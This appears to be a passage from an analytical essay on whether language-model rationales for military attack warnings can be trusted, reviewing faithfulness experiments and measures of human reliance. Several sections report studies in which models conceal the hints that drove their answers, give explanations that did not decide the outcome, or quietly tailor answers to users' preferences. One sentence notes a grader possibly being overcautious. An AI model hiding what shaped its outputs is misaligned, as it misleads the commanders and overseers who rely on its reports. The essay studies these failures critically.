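- Accuracy is whether the text agrees with the SHAP list.
- Completeness is how much of the list appears in the text.
- Fluency is how closely the style matches sample texts that a user has written.
- Conciseness depends on the number of words per input. If the limit is 15 words, a text about two inputs gets full marks up to 30 words, half marks at 45 and none from 60.

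GPT-4o assigns the first three grades, and a formula calculates the fourth. GPT-4o agreed with human graders 96 percent of the time on 50 test texts for accuracy and another 50 for completeness. Zytek and colleagues then varied the number of example texts in the prompt. Each grade below is out of 4 and is averaged over nine sets of texts about houses, students, mushrooms and PDF files.

| Examples in the prompt | Accuracy | Completeness | Fluency | Conciseness | Total |
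|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.00 | 4.00 | 2.47 | 0.85 | 11.32 |
| Five written by people | 3.11 | 3.29 | 3.64 | 3.67 | 13.71 |
| One written by a person, three by the model | 3.80 | 3.80 | 3.70 | 3.73 | 15.03 |

Five human examples lowered accuracy but raised the total score, because the texts became shorter and closer to the desired style. Users can give accuracy more weight in that score, and anyone grading military warnings should do so.

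Some of the lost accuracy came from grading errors by GPT-4o. One set of examples used phrases such as "larger file size", which GPT-4o could not check because the list did not include typical sizes, so the texts based on those examples scored zero for accuracy. GPT-4o also marked a correct text about a poisonous mushroom as inaccurate, possibly because its safety training made it overcautious. It may also be unreliable when grading rationales for invasion warnings.

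*How good is my story?* (2024) describes a method in which a second language model extracts the claims from a narrative so that software can compare them with the SHAP table. Assumptions that the table cannot confirm are harder to grade. For these, the paper explores perplexity, a measure of how predictable a text is to a language model. A familiar phrase about troops moving under cover of darkness would probably score well whether or not it was true.

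A military example shows that a high test score is not evidence that explanations are useful. *Interpreting Decision-Making Behavior in AI-Piloted Aircraft in Aerial Combat Scenarios* (2025), by researchers in Nanjing, presents software that explains an AI pilot's maneuvers in simulated dogfights. The software learned from five-second flight recordings that a rule-based program had labeled with sentences. Its output matched the expected sentence exactly in 96.84 percent of test cases. The researchers seem to have created rotated and shifted copies of the recordings before setting test cases aside, so near-duplicates may have inflated the score. More importantly, the software receives the paths of the two aircraft but no data from inside the AI pilot, so even a perfect score would mean only that it had learned to repeat the rule-based program's interpretation of those paths. The paper concludes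 that the method can build trust between humans and AI, but reports no test with pilots.

Readers' approval isn't conclusive either. In the XAIstories surveys, lay readers found the stories convincing in 93.2 percent of cases. But when other participants had to decide on a loan, the same share, 44.1 percent, agreed with the model after reading a story as after seeing a SHAP chart.

A grade based on the text alone also cannot show whether a warning is true. If the 38 trucks were on their way to Monday's exercise, the warning model would have received the same two inputs and calculated the same SHAP scores. The language model could then have written the same paragraph, which would have earned the same grade.

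## Does the rationale report what really produced the warning?

Comparing a rationale with its sources can't establish whether those sources produced the warning. To test that, researchers can add a cue to the prompt and check whether the rationale mentions it, or alter the reasoning and check whether the answer changes. Most of these experiments use quiz questions, and they test language models that make the judgment themselves, which only some of the five methods involve. If a separate warning model calculated the 62 percent for the border, a language model that received only that figure has no information about how it was calculated, so its explanation could be right only by luck.

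### Planting a cue

Turpin and colleagues ran an influential version of the cue test in 2023. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Turpin's team arranged multiple-choice questions in the prompt so that the correct option always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that letter even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36 percent. The models' written explanations never mentioned the pattern and instead gave detailed arguments for the wrong answers.

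Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 open-weight reasoning models in a similar way:

1. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint.
2. It answered them again with a hint that pointed to a wrong option, such as a sentence stating that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. Young counted a hint as influential only if the model's answer changed and the new answer was the hinted one. Hints given in words did this 10,276 times, in about a third of the runs.
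4. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, read the reasoning in those cases and judged whether it acknowledged relying on the hint. In 7,161 cases it did.

The disclosure rate is therefore 7,161 divided by 10,276, or 69.7 percent. In the other 3,115 cases, the hint changed the answer and the reasoning did not acknowledge it. The rate excludes cases where the model resisted the hint, so a model that is easily misled but always discloses the hint would get a perfect score.

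Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained little of the difference. The measured rate also depends on the judging method. A second method, which searched for keywords and sent only unclear cases to a panel of models, gave an overall rate of 82.6 percent.

These figures are much higher than those from 2025, but the difference is weak evidence of progress. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues found disclosure rates of 25 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek-R1. Young found a rate of 74.8 percent for DeepSeek-R1, nominally the same model. Young's hints were more explicit, the judge may have applied a broader definition of acknowledgment, and DeepSeek may have updated the model. The newer DeepSeek model's 15-point lead over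 R1 in Young's test is better evidence of progress, though it comes from one company.

How often the reasoning disclosed an influential hint depended heavily on the kind of hint. The rate was 79.4 percent for hints presented as coming from a stolen answer key, but only 53.9 percent for those attributed to the professor. It was lowest, at 35.5 percent, for hints that the model had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation. Similarly, a warning system in a headquarters may repeat yesterday's assessment or agree with the intelligence chief's opinion if it has access to them. If the quiz results carry over, its rationale would often omit those influences.

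The final answer may also omit a hint that the reasoning trace discloses. A keyword search found references to the hint in about 87.5 percent of traces but only 28.6 percent of final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero. Keywords are a crude measure, since a text can mention a professor without relying on one, but the gap is too large to dismiss. A commander who receives only the final text may learn much less than the disclosure rates for traces suggest. Chen and colleagues also found that unfaithful traces tended to be longer than faithful ones, so a trace's length is no reassurance that it is faithful.

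### Cutting or altering the reasoning

A reasoning trace can mention all the right inputs and still have no effect on the answer. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested for this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They had a model write a few sentences of reasoning, removed some or all of them, and asked for the answer each time. If the answer is the same without any reasoning, the reasoning probably didn't produce it.

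The reasoning changed the answer less than 10 percent of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60 percent of the time on algebra problems. The model could already answer most of the science questions without reasoning, which may be why the reasoning mattered so little there. If a model can likewise reach a warning without reasoning, the rationale it gives may have played no part in producing that warning.

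The researchers also inserted mistakes into the model's reasoning. In one problem, 30 percent of a population own a television, and 24 percent of those owners have at least four. The model originally multiplied the two figures and correctly got 7.2 percent. When the researchers changed 24 to 20 in the reasoning, the model continued from there, got 6 percent and chose a wrong option, so the written steps did affect the answer in this case. A developer could test the border warning in the same way by changing "38 trucks" to "6 trucks" in the trace. If the model still concluded that an attack was likely, the number of trucks in the trace would have had little effect on its conclusion.

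This experiment predates today's reasoning models, so its percentages are mainly of historical interest. It also tests only part of faithfulness. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation written after the answer was settled can still be accurate. Reasoning that changes the answer may also leave out what led the model to reason that way.

*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) combines the two approaches by planting the cue inside the reasoning trace. In one example, the inserted text tells the model to leave out Einstein because pseudo-scientific groups have co-opted his name. The paper then tests whether the model discloses why Einstein is missing. Overall, as the title indicates, the inserted text affects the output but models don't disclose its influence.

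Researchers can also sometimes trace the computation inside a model. Barez and colleagues describe a case in which the prompt contained a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out a derivation that ended in 4, but its internal activity showed that it had worked backward from the hint, producing an intermediate value of 0.8 because that value would lead to 4. A model could assemble a rationale for a warning in the same way, using indicators that fit a conclusion already present in the prompt.

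### Cues that arrive as data

In most of these tests, the cue is in the user's question, but an early-warning system gets most of its information from sensor logs, databases and retrieved reports. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested whether that difference matters. They gave 15 open-weight models questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees, along with a cue about the user's preferences. The cue appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, which is a request the model sends to other software. It was either a plain summary of the preference or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer it.

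The researchers then counted how often the trace recorded a decision to tailor the answer to the preference. All 15 models recorded this less often when the cue came through a tool, and less often when they had to infer the preference. The researchers also calculated the share of all answers that followed the preference without such a record. This share was between 3 and 21 percentage points higher for tool results than for user messages, depending on the model.

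Asking for better disclosure did not reliably help. When the prompt told the models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source, the gap narrowed for seven models and widened for four. For some of the seven, it narrowed mainly because the models got worse at disclosing cues in the user's message.

A user's politics is a different kind of input from a count of trucks, and a model might report a radar reading more readily than the fact that it was accommodating the user. The result applies more directly to a system that retrieves a commander's old memos. The model could shift its assessment toward the commander's known views without including this in its rationale, and the commander would mistake the assessment for independent confirmation.

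### Incomplete or unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that cue tests confuse unfaithfulness with incompleteness. A few paragraphs can't describe everything that happens inside a model, so some influences will always be missing. They tested this by generating many explanations for each answer. When the hint was a professor's opinion, at least one of 16 explanations from a small Google model mentioned it almost 90 percent of the time. For two small Llama models, the rate stayed below 50 percent. When the hint was in the question's metadata or in a visual pattern, generating more explanations made little difference.

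The objection is a good reason not to treat every omission as a false account. It is less helpful to a commander, who usually receives one rationale, not 16. If that rationale leaves out the influence that decided the answer, the commander is misinformed, whether the text was unfaithful or merely incomplete.

Unfaithful explanations also occur without planted cues. Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models whether X is bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y is bigger than X. Some models systematically answered yes to both, with a coherent argument each time. The rate reached 13 percent for one production model but was 0.37 percent for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning on. Both of these models did badly in Chen's cue test, so a model that rarely contradicts itself can still leave out what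 influenced its answer.

The best evidence in favor of explanations comes from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* by Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), who reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. If a model's explanation for diagnosing heart disease is the patient's age, for example, an observer should expect a different answer for a much younger patient. The researchers had 18 models answer yes-or-no questions about health, business and ethics. Five other models then predicted the first models' answers to slightly altered questions, with and without seeing their explanations.

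The gain in prediction accuracy is measured as a share of the largest gain possible. If predictions are right 80 percent of the time without the explanation and 85 percent with it, the gain is 5 of a possible 20 points, or 25 percent. The actual gains ranged from 11 to 37 percent, so every model's explanations contained some real information about how that model decided. A model's own explanation also improved predictions more than one written by a different model that had given the same answer, even if the other model was stronger. This is a reason against having one model issue the warning and another write the reasons.

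But between 5 and 15 percent of the explanations, depending on the model, led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. The stated principle was clear and easy to apply, but it had not decided the first answer.

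None of these studies includes the leading models of late 2026, and none uses military warnings. Developers still often rely on reasoning traces to explain how a model works. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 1,000 recent papers that used such reasoning, and 217 had central claims that depended on the traces being faithful. Among papers on autonomous systems, 14 of 37 did.

### Stated confidence

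A rationale can correctly report what caused a warning and still misstate how likely an attack is. It might correctly attribute the warning to the trucks and the hour, for example, but call an attack "highly likely" when only one in ten similar warnings has come true. To check for this in the border warning, a reader would compare the warning model's estimate of 62 percent, the likelihood that the prose suggests, and how often such warnings prove right.

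A model's explanation can make readers too confident in its answer. Palod and colleagues summarize a 2025 study in which Steyvers and colleagues compared readers' confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence. Readers who saw the default explanations overestimated how accurate the answers were. Asking the model to state its confidence in words is an imperfect solution, especially for military warning, which needs specialized knowledge. Palod and colleagues also cite a study by Xiong and colleagues, which found that models often overstate their confidence, particularly on tasks that need such knowledge.

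In *LLM Forensic Evaluation*, a project funded by the US Office of Naval Research, Nias, Aryal and colleagues had reviewers rate 240 language-model answers. Some of the prompts came from naval scenarios, such as deciding whether an approaching object is a ship or whether to engage an adversary's vessel. On a scale from 1 to 5, the answers averaged 2.2 for communicating uncertainty clearly, but well above the midpoint for plausibility and for supporting action. The reviewers agreed only weakly on some of these ratings, so the averages are rough, but they suggest that the answers helped readers act more than they helped them recognize uncertainty.

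A model may also guess when it lacks the information it needs. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which models still classified the sentiment of a text after researchers had removed every word that expressed any. In Nemkova's test, Llama predicted a sharp rise in deaths every time, although the prompt gave it almost no information to reason from. If the vehicle counter near the border failed and the prompt contained no count, the model should respond that no estimate is possible. Developers can test for such guessing before a system goes into service by leaving out the count and checking whether the model still produces a confident warning.

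### Does a commander need a faithful rationale?

Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 correctly, partly through a shortcut that combined rough estimates. When it was asked how it had done so, its explanation was the method taught in school, adding the digits and carrying the one. Barez and colleagues count this explanation as unfaithful, but its unfaithfulness would hardly matter to someone who needed the sum, because anyone can check the answer by adding 36 and 59 themselves.

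The main reply to the faithfulness tests extends this point to harder questions. A commander needs to know whether an attack is coming, and an accurate account of how the model produced its warning is useful only if it helps answer that question. Herrewijnen and colleagues propose treating a model's explanations as arguments for people to evaluate. In medicine, for example, a model could present the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis and leave the decision to the doctor. Military staffs can treat a human analyst's report the same way. Even if the analyst started with a hunch, other people can examine any photographs of bridging equipment in the report.

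The false report about the Chinese ship supports this reply. A pointer to the relevant line of the manifest would have let officers check the claim about nuclear components without knowing how the chatbot had arrived at it, even if something other than that line had influenced the chatbot.

The reply holds only if the text contains something the reader can check. In about 35 of the 240 answers that Nias and colleagues studied (14.6 percent), reviewers found the text clear, plausible and actionable but saw little indication of its sources or assumptions. Such an answer gives the reader neither a faithful account of what produced it nor usable evidence.

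A model that has to justify a warning can usually find true facts that support it, because a tense border produces hostile speeches and troop movements all the time. If the model would have found such facts whether or not an attack was coming, confirming them adds little. A faithful rationale would at least identify the facts that caused the model to issue a warning this time.

Herrewijnen and colleagues accept a version of this limit. They write that explanations may be useful even when their faithfulness is doubtful, but also that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon". These claims are compatible if the commander uses the explanation as a list of things to investigate and bases the decision on the findings. They conflict if the commander treats the explanation as a reason to trust the system, because an unfaithful explanation contains no reliable information about why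 the system issued the warning.

### When the real cause is a faulty sensor

Suppose the satellite's clock is wrong by twelve hours. The satellite detected the 38 trucks at 14:10, when that number is normal, but the data give the time as 02:10, when there are usually six. The warning model produces its estimate of 62 percent, and a language model writes that a large column is near the crossing, that a minister made a threatening speech on Tuesday and that Monday's exercise could serve as cover.

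The commander's staff open the image and count 38 trucks. A radar image looks much the same by day and by night, so it doesn't expose the clock error. They also find the speech and the newspaper notice, and both are genuine. Every statement has passed a check and the staff are more confident than before, but the warning is still worthless because it came from an error that nobody looked for.

A faithful rationale would have been more useful here, though it would not have revealed the fault by itself. The model had no information about the clock, so the rationale could at most have shown that the estimate depended heavily on the hour. That would have given someone a reason to check the time against another source, but the unfaithful rationale led the staff to check the speech instead.

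Barez and colleagues give a similar example from driving. A car's vision system misclassifies a cyclist as a fixed sign, and the written explanation is that there are no obstacles ahead. Engineers who believe the explanation will look for the wrong fault. Like the border case, this example is hypothetical. No public experiment appears to have tested whether rationales for military warnings reveal sensor faults.

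Petrov's false alarm in September 1983 shows how a rationale could cite genuine sources without reporting what produced the warning. A language model could have justified the warning by citing reports of the new American missiles due to arrive in Europe that autumn. Those reports would have been genuine and easy to check, but sunlight on clouds had set off the alarm. Checking them would have taken time better spent on the ground radar.

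For slower warnings, the staff could run the system again without the timestamp and see whether the estimate falls. This is a fairly clean test for a conventional warning model. But Herrewijnen and colleagues note that a language model may give different answers to the same prompt, and that removing a comma can change its output. If a language model makes the judgment, the staff would need several runs with the timestamp and several without it before they could attribute a difference to the timestamp.

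## What would make trust in a warning justified?

In the example of the faulty clock, the staff came to trust a warning more, although the system was no more reliable than before. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021) distinguish such trust from *warranted* trust, which is caused by the system's real ability to do its job. Warranted trust is close to justified trust, but it comes with a test: it would fall if somebody secretly made the system worse.

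### Trust that depends on the system

An attractive user interface is their example of a bad reason for trust. A company with a large budget may build both a good model and an attractive interface, so the two often go together. But a user who trusts the model because of its interface would keep trusting it even if the model broke. A polished rationale can have the same effect. If a language model writes equally well about attacks and false alarms, trust based on the writing is unwarranted, even when the warning turns out to be right. Trust based on a standard format, like that of the report on the Chinese ship, is unwarranted for the same reason.

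Whether trust is justified also depends on what people trust a system to do, which Jacovi and colleagues call the contract. A commander might trust the border system to catch nine attacks in ten, but not to tell an exercise from an invasion. The right contract depends on the mission. Wood (2026) points out in *AI, Trust, and Teaming* that an army fighting another army might find a highly lethal drone trustworthy, while a peacekeeping force might not trust the same drone at all.

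Warranted trust can have two sources. *Intrinsic* trust comes from understanding how the system actually reached its output and finding that the process matches one's own idea of sound reasoning. *Extrinsic* trust comes from past performance, like a patient's trust in a doctor with a long history of correct diagnoses. It depends on good evaluation, so the test cases have to resemble the cases in which people will later rely on the system.

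Jacovi and colleagues also propose an experiment in which researchers measure people's trust in a system, change the system's real quality and measure trust again. For the border system, a developer could run an exercise in which some officers unknowingly receive warnings based on random vehicle counts. The same language model would write the rationales for the real and the random warnings. If officers accept just as many of the random warnings, their trust doesn't depend on how well the system works.

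### Understanding or track record?

The faithfulness experiments weaken the case for intrinsic trust, because a rationale may leave out what decided the answer. A track record avoids this problem, because people can count how often a system was right without knowing how it works. Durán and Formanek's *Grounds for trust* (2019) likewise argues that researchers are justified in believing a computer simulation's results if the process is reliable, meaning it yields trustworthy results most of the time.

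In *From Reliability to Fit*, a US Army War College commentary, Pfaff (2026) argues that a reliability standard suits some military AI systems better than others. It works for a classifier that identifies enemy vehicles, because soldiers can in principle check whether the object was a tank, and developers can retrain the model if it wasn't. It works less well for generative systems that write plans, predict enemy behavior or assess intent. Nobody can know in advance whether such outputs are right, and people may still disagree afterward, since a plan may fail even if it was the best one available, or succeed even if it rested on a spurious correlation. Pfaff adds that very reliable systems can be dangerous because people stop watching them closely.

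Pfaff would instead judge how well the whole team of people and machines fits its environment. A team fits well if it has an accurate picture of the situation, produces plausible explanations and revises them as events unfold.

This argument is stronger for plans than for warnings. Nobody can fight a war again with a different plan, but people can check a warning of an attack within three days against what happened, regardless of whether a classifier or a language model issued it. The forecasting rankings described earlier scored language models this way. The important difference is whether people can check an output later, and generative systems produce both kinds. Fit also needs its own track record, since Pfaff wants commanders and staffs to assess it over repeated decisions. In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026)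 defend this kind of record, arguing that if people working with an AI have outperformed both the people alone and the AI alone, that history is evidence that the combination is reliable for the task.

Pfaff's objection still partly holds. An assessment that an enemy wants to intimidate its neighbor rather than invade may never be clearly confirmed or refuted. And if a warning leads the commander to reinforce the border and the enemy then calls off the attack, the successful warning will look like a false alarm in the record.

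Track records are also short when attacks are rare. If a system has issued 13 warnings and attacks followed two of them, 15 percent were correct, but with so few cases the long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 45 percent. For a nuclear missile attack there are no past cases, so the record can show how often a system raises false alarms but not whether it would detect a real attack. Ferrario and colleagues note that researchers know little about how well a team's past performance holds up when developers update the system or people change how they work.

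Even a long and excellent record can mislead. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) discusses a 2016 neural network that sorted about 1,850 identity photographs into criminals and non-criminals. Its makers reported about 95 percent accuracy. Durán argues that this score did not justify them in believing that somebody is a criminal because of their face. On this view, reliability also depends on sound methods, expert knowledge and scrutiny by other scientists.

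A warning model could have a similar flaw. If analysts ordered sharper satellite images in the weeks before past attacks, a model trained on the archive might learn to predict attacks from image sharpness. It would score well on old cases and fail on new ones. An explanation that revealed this reliance on sharpness would be valuable, so a track record doesn't make explanations unnecessary. A commander can learn from a good track record how often warnings like this one come true. An explanation is useful if it helps the commander judge the current warning more accurately than that average would.

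### When most warnings are false

How much better depends on the base rate, the share of watched periods in which an attack occurs. Suppose a headquarters watches for 10,000 periods and an attack comes in 100 of them. Its system detects 90 percent of attacks and raises a false alarm in 5 percent of quiet periods.

- The 100 attacks produce 90 true warnings.
- The 9,900 quiet periods produce 495 false warnings.
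- Of the 585 warnings, 90 are true, which is 15.4 percent.

The system is still useful, because a warning raises the estimated chance of an attack from 1 percent to 15.4 percent. But a commander who believes every warning will be wrong about 85 percent of the time.

Suppose each warning comes with a rationale so convincing that the commander accepts 90 percent of the true warnings and 90 percent of the false ones. The commander then accepts 81 true warnings and, on average, 445.5 false ones, so still only 15.4 percent of the accepted warnings are true. With a different rationale, the commander accepts 90 percent of the true warnings but only 30 percent of the false ones. The commander then accepts 81 true warnings and, on average, 148.5 false ones, so 35.3 percent of the accepted warnings are true. The commander catches as many attacks as before but responds to a third as many false alarms.

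Likelihood ratios give the same result more quickly. A warning's likelihood ratio is how many times as likely the warning is in an attack period as in a quiet one, which here is 18 (90 percent divided by 5 percent). The odds of an attack before any warning are 1 to 99, so a warning raises them to 18 to 99, or 2 to 11. That is a probability of 2 in 13, or 15.4 percent.

A rationale's likelihood ratio is the acceptance rate for true warnings divided by the rate for false ones. For the first rationale it is 90 divided by 90, or 1, which leaves the odds unchanged. For the second it is 90 divided by 30, or 3, which raises the odds that an accepted warning is true to 6 to 11, a probability of 35.3 percent. For an accepted warning to be as likely true as false, the ratio would have to be 5.5. A commander who accepted 90 percent of true warnings would then have to reject about 84 percent of false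 ones.

The 495 false warnings are hard to distinguish from real ones because they come from the quiet periods that the warning model rated most like attacks. The language model or the reader needs extra information, such as the notice about Monday's exercise, to tell them apart.

### Measuring what people accept

An experiment on rationales should therefore report two numbers, how often people accept correct outputs and how often they accept incorrect ones. Researchers often combine them into a single figure. Palod and colleagues use one that they call false trust:

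> False trust = incorrect answers that people judged correct ÷ all answers that people judged correct

In the example, false trust is 84.6 percent with the first rationale and 64.7 percent with the second. As Palod and colleagues recognize, a weakness of the formula is that people can score well by rejecting nearly everything. An officer who accepted one true warning and rejected the other 584 would have a false trust of zero despite ignoring 89 attacks.

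False trust also depends on what share of the AI's answers are correct. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, half were. If participants in such an experiment accepted 90 percent of correct answers and 30 percent of incorrect ones, as in the second example, false trust would be only 25 percent. A commander who expected a similar figure from real warnings would badly underestimate false trust, because false warnings are much more common than true ones.

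Another difficulty is that people may agree with an AI without relying on it. An officer who already expected an attack will accept the warning whether or not the rationale has any effect. Many researchers therefore ask people for their own judgment first, then show them the AI's advice and let them revise. *Relative AI reliance* (RAIR) and *relative self-reliance* (RSR) are two measures for experiments of this kind. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas that amount to the following:

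> RAIR = cases in which the person switched to the AI's correct answer ÷ all cases in which the person was wrong at first and the AI was right

> RSR = cases in which the person kept their own correct answer ÷ all cases in which the person was right at first and the AI was wrong

Suppose an officer at first doubts 20 true warnings and 40 false ones. After reading the rationales, the officer accepts 12 of the true warnings and 10 of the false ones. RAIR is 12 out of 20, or 60 percent. RSR is 30 out of 40, or 75 percent, because the officer still doubts 30 of the false warnings. A rationale that only persuades tends to raise RAIR and lower RSR.

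Both measures ignore cases in which the person and the AI agreed at first. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review by Raees and Papangelis (2026), includes these cases in a table of all eight combinations of first judgment, advice and final decision. If an officer believes a false alarm, reads that it is based on flashes near sunlit clouds and then rejects it, neither measure counts the correction, though enabling such corrections may be the best thing a rationale can do. The measures also need a first judgment made without the AI, and a commander who hears of a possible attack only through the warning can't give one. Of the 22 experiments in the review, 20 used novices.

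### Telling information from readiness to accept

Signal detection theory was developed to describe how people pick out a faint signal from noise, such as an aircraft on a radar screen. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply it to people who receive advice from an AI. The theory separates two things that both affect acceptance:

- *Sensitivity*, written d′, is a measure of discrimination.
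- The *criterion*, written c, is how much it takes to make the person accept any advice. A negative value means that the person accepts readily, and a positive value means that the person is reluctant.

The formulas use H, the acceptance rate for correct advice, and F, the rate for incorrect advice:

> d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

> c = −0.5 × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

Z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so 50 percent becomes 0, 84 percent becomes about 1 and 16 percent becomes about −1. The standard version assumes that true and false cases form bell curves of equal width, which may not hold for real warnings.

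The table applies the measures to the 585 warnings from the example. All the acceptance rates are invented.

| What the officer receives | True warnings accepted | False warnings accepted | All warnings accepted | False trust | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning only | 60% | 30% | 35% | 73% | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| Forceful rationale | 90% | 69.3% | 72% | 81% | 0.78 | −0.89 |
| Equally convincing rationale for every warning | 90% | 90% | 90% | 85% | 0 | −1.28 |
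| Informative rationale | 90% | 30% | 39% | 65% | 1.81 | −0.38 |

The forceful rationale leaves d′ at 0.78. The officer is no better at telling true warnings from false ones, but needs less convincing. The equally convincing rationale is worse because it removes the modest ability the officer had without it. The informative rationale more than doubles d′.

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) shows why researchers should measure how much evidence people need before deciding, as well as how accurate they are. In the experiment, 290 participants decided whether a set of 16 words contained a certain theme. Some received a recommendation and an explanation from a simulated AI that was right 70 percent of the time. They needed less evidence to decide that the theme was present than people who had no help. The different kinds of AI help had no significant overall effect on accuracy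 or sensitivity, so measuring accuracy alone would have missed the change.

### What ratings and agreement hide

Trust questionnaires are common and easy to run, but they can't show whether a system earned trust by informing people or by persuading them. An officer may rate a system highly because its rationales exposed several weak alerts, or because every alert sounded strong. People's reports of their own reliance also match their behavior only roughly. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), such reports explained only 18 percent of the variation in how often people followed the AI's advice.

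Trust questionnaires can miss differences in how people rely on an AI. Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, had 57 people with some experience of AI review 20 alerts about cyberattacks on drones, 14 of which were correct. Some participants could question a chatbot about each alert, others had a dashboard based on the same evidence, and a control group had no explanation. Average trust was almost the same for the chatbot (4.23) and the dashboard (4.20). But average RSR was 0.11 with the chatbot and 0.29 with the dashboard, so people with the chatbot were more likely to abandon a correct judgment when the AI was wrong.

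Overall agreement with the system would also have been misleading. People agreed with it 74 percent of the time without explanations, 86 percent with the dashboard and 89 percent with the chatbot, but someone who judged every alert correctly would have agreed only 70 percent of the time. The explanations improved accuracy from 62 percent to 74 percent with the dashboard and 71 percent with the chatbot, so the chatbot produced the most agreement but not the most accurate judgments.

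In the example of the border warnings, two officers could each accept 39 percent of the 585 warnings. One accepts 90 percent of the true warnings and 30 percent of the false ones, while the other accepts 39 percent of both. They agree with the system equally often, but the second officer is no better than chance at telling true warnings from false ones.

A combined score for appropriate reliance can rise even when people get no better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised such a score by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But they made people follow advice more often, with no measurable difference between correct and incorrect advice, and the paper cautions that the gain is not evidence of better discrimination. Accepting more advice tends to raise a combined score when most advice is correct, as does rejecting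 more warnings when most are false. An officer who rejected all 585 warnings would be right 85 percent of the time but would miss every attack.

### The cost of being wrong

A 15.4 percent chance of attack may be more than enough reason to act, depending on how much harm each possible mistake would cause. At odds of 2 to 11, a commander who knows only that a warning has arrived should respond if failing to respond to a real attack would cause more than 5.5 times as much extra harm as responding to a false alarm.

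An informative rationale changes that threshold. If the commander accepts 90 percent of true warnings and 30 percent of false ones, the odds that an accepted warning is true are 6 to 11, so responding is right if a missed attack is more than about 1.8 times as harmful as a false response. The rejected warnings include 9 true ones and 346.5 false ones, so responding to those is right only if a missed attack is more than 38.5 times as harmful. Between these two limits, the commander should respond only to accepted warnings. Above 38.5 the commander should respond to every warning, and below 1.8 to none, whatever the rationale.

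Persuasion can help when missing an attack is much worse than responding to a false warning. In the table, the officer who receives only the warning accepts 54 of the 90 true warnings. The forceful rationale raises this to 81, but the officer also accepts about 194 more false warnings. That is a good trade if a missed attack does more than about 7.2 times as much harm as a false response. The informative rationale produces the same 27 extra correct responses with no extra false alarms, so it is better whatever the relative harm of the two errors.

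Signal detection theory can turn the harm from each kind of error into a target for how often to accept warnings. *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* gives the ideal criterion as the natural logarithm of β, divided by d′, where β is the number of false warnings for each true one, multiplied by the harm of a false response and divided by the harm of a missed attack. With 5.5 false warnings for each true one, β is 0.55 if a missed attack is ten times as harmful as a false response. For the officer with a d′ of 0.78, the ideal criterion is then −0.77, so the officer should accept about 88 percent of true warnings and 65 percent of false ones. If a missed attack is three times as harmful, the same officer should accept about 35 percent of true warnings and 12 percent of false ones.

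The old complaint that commanders ignore warnings can be correct, and a persuasive text can bring a reluctant officer closer to accepting warnings as readily as they should. Berger and colleagues find that people often take too little advice from an AI that is more accurate than they are. But the AI was right in 77 percent of the cases they studied, while only 15.4 percent of the warnings in this example are true. An order to respond more readily could produce the same shift as a forceful rationale, and everyone would know that the officer had received an instruction, not new evidence.

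The harm done by acting on a false alarm depends on what the commander does. Recalling crews from leave does little harm, but firing on another country's troops could start the war that the warning predicted. The same warning can therefore justify recalling the crews without justifying opening fire.

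## Do written rationales help people reject wrong answers?

There is little good evidence that written rationales help people reject wrong answers. Two experiments from 2026 tested rationales written by language models on members of the public. In an experiment led by the US Army Research Laboratory, rationales made people follow the AI more often but did not make them more accurate. In an experiment at Arizona State University, people were somewhat better at judging the AI's answers with every kind of explanation, and those given two-sided explanations accepted the fewest wrong answers. But the groups were too small to support firm conclusions.

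### What earlier experiments found

Early studies of explainable AI often reported that explanations improved people's decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in these studies was usually much better at the task than the people. In one experiment on fake hotel reviews, people were right 51 percent of the time on their own and 75 percent with the AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87 percent of the time, so they would have done better by letting it decide. Anything that made these people agree with the AI more often would have raised their scores, even a text with no information about when the AI was wrong.

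Bansal and colleagues chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as an unaided person. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from the American law school admission test. Everyone who had the AI's help received its answer and a confidence score, and some also received an explanation. On beer reviews, people were right 82 percent of the time when working alone, 89 percent with the answer and score, and 88 percent when they also received an explanation.

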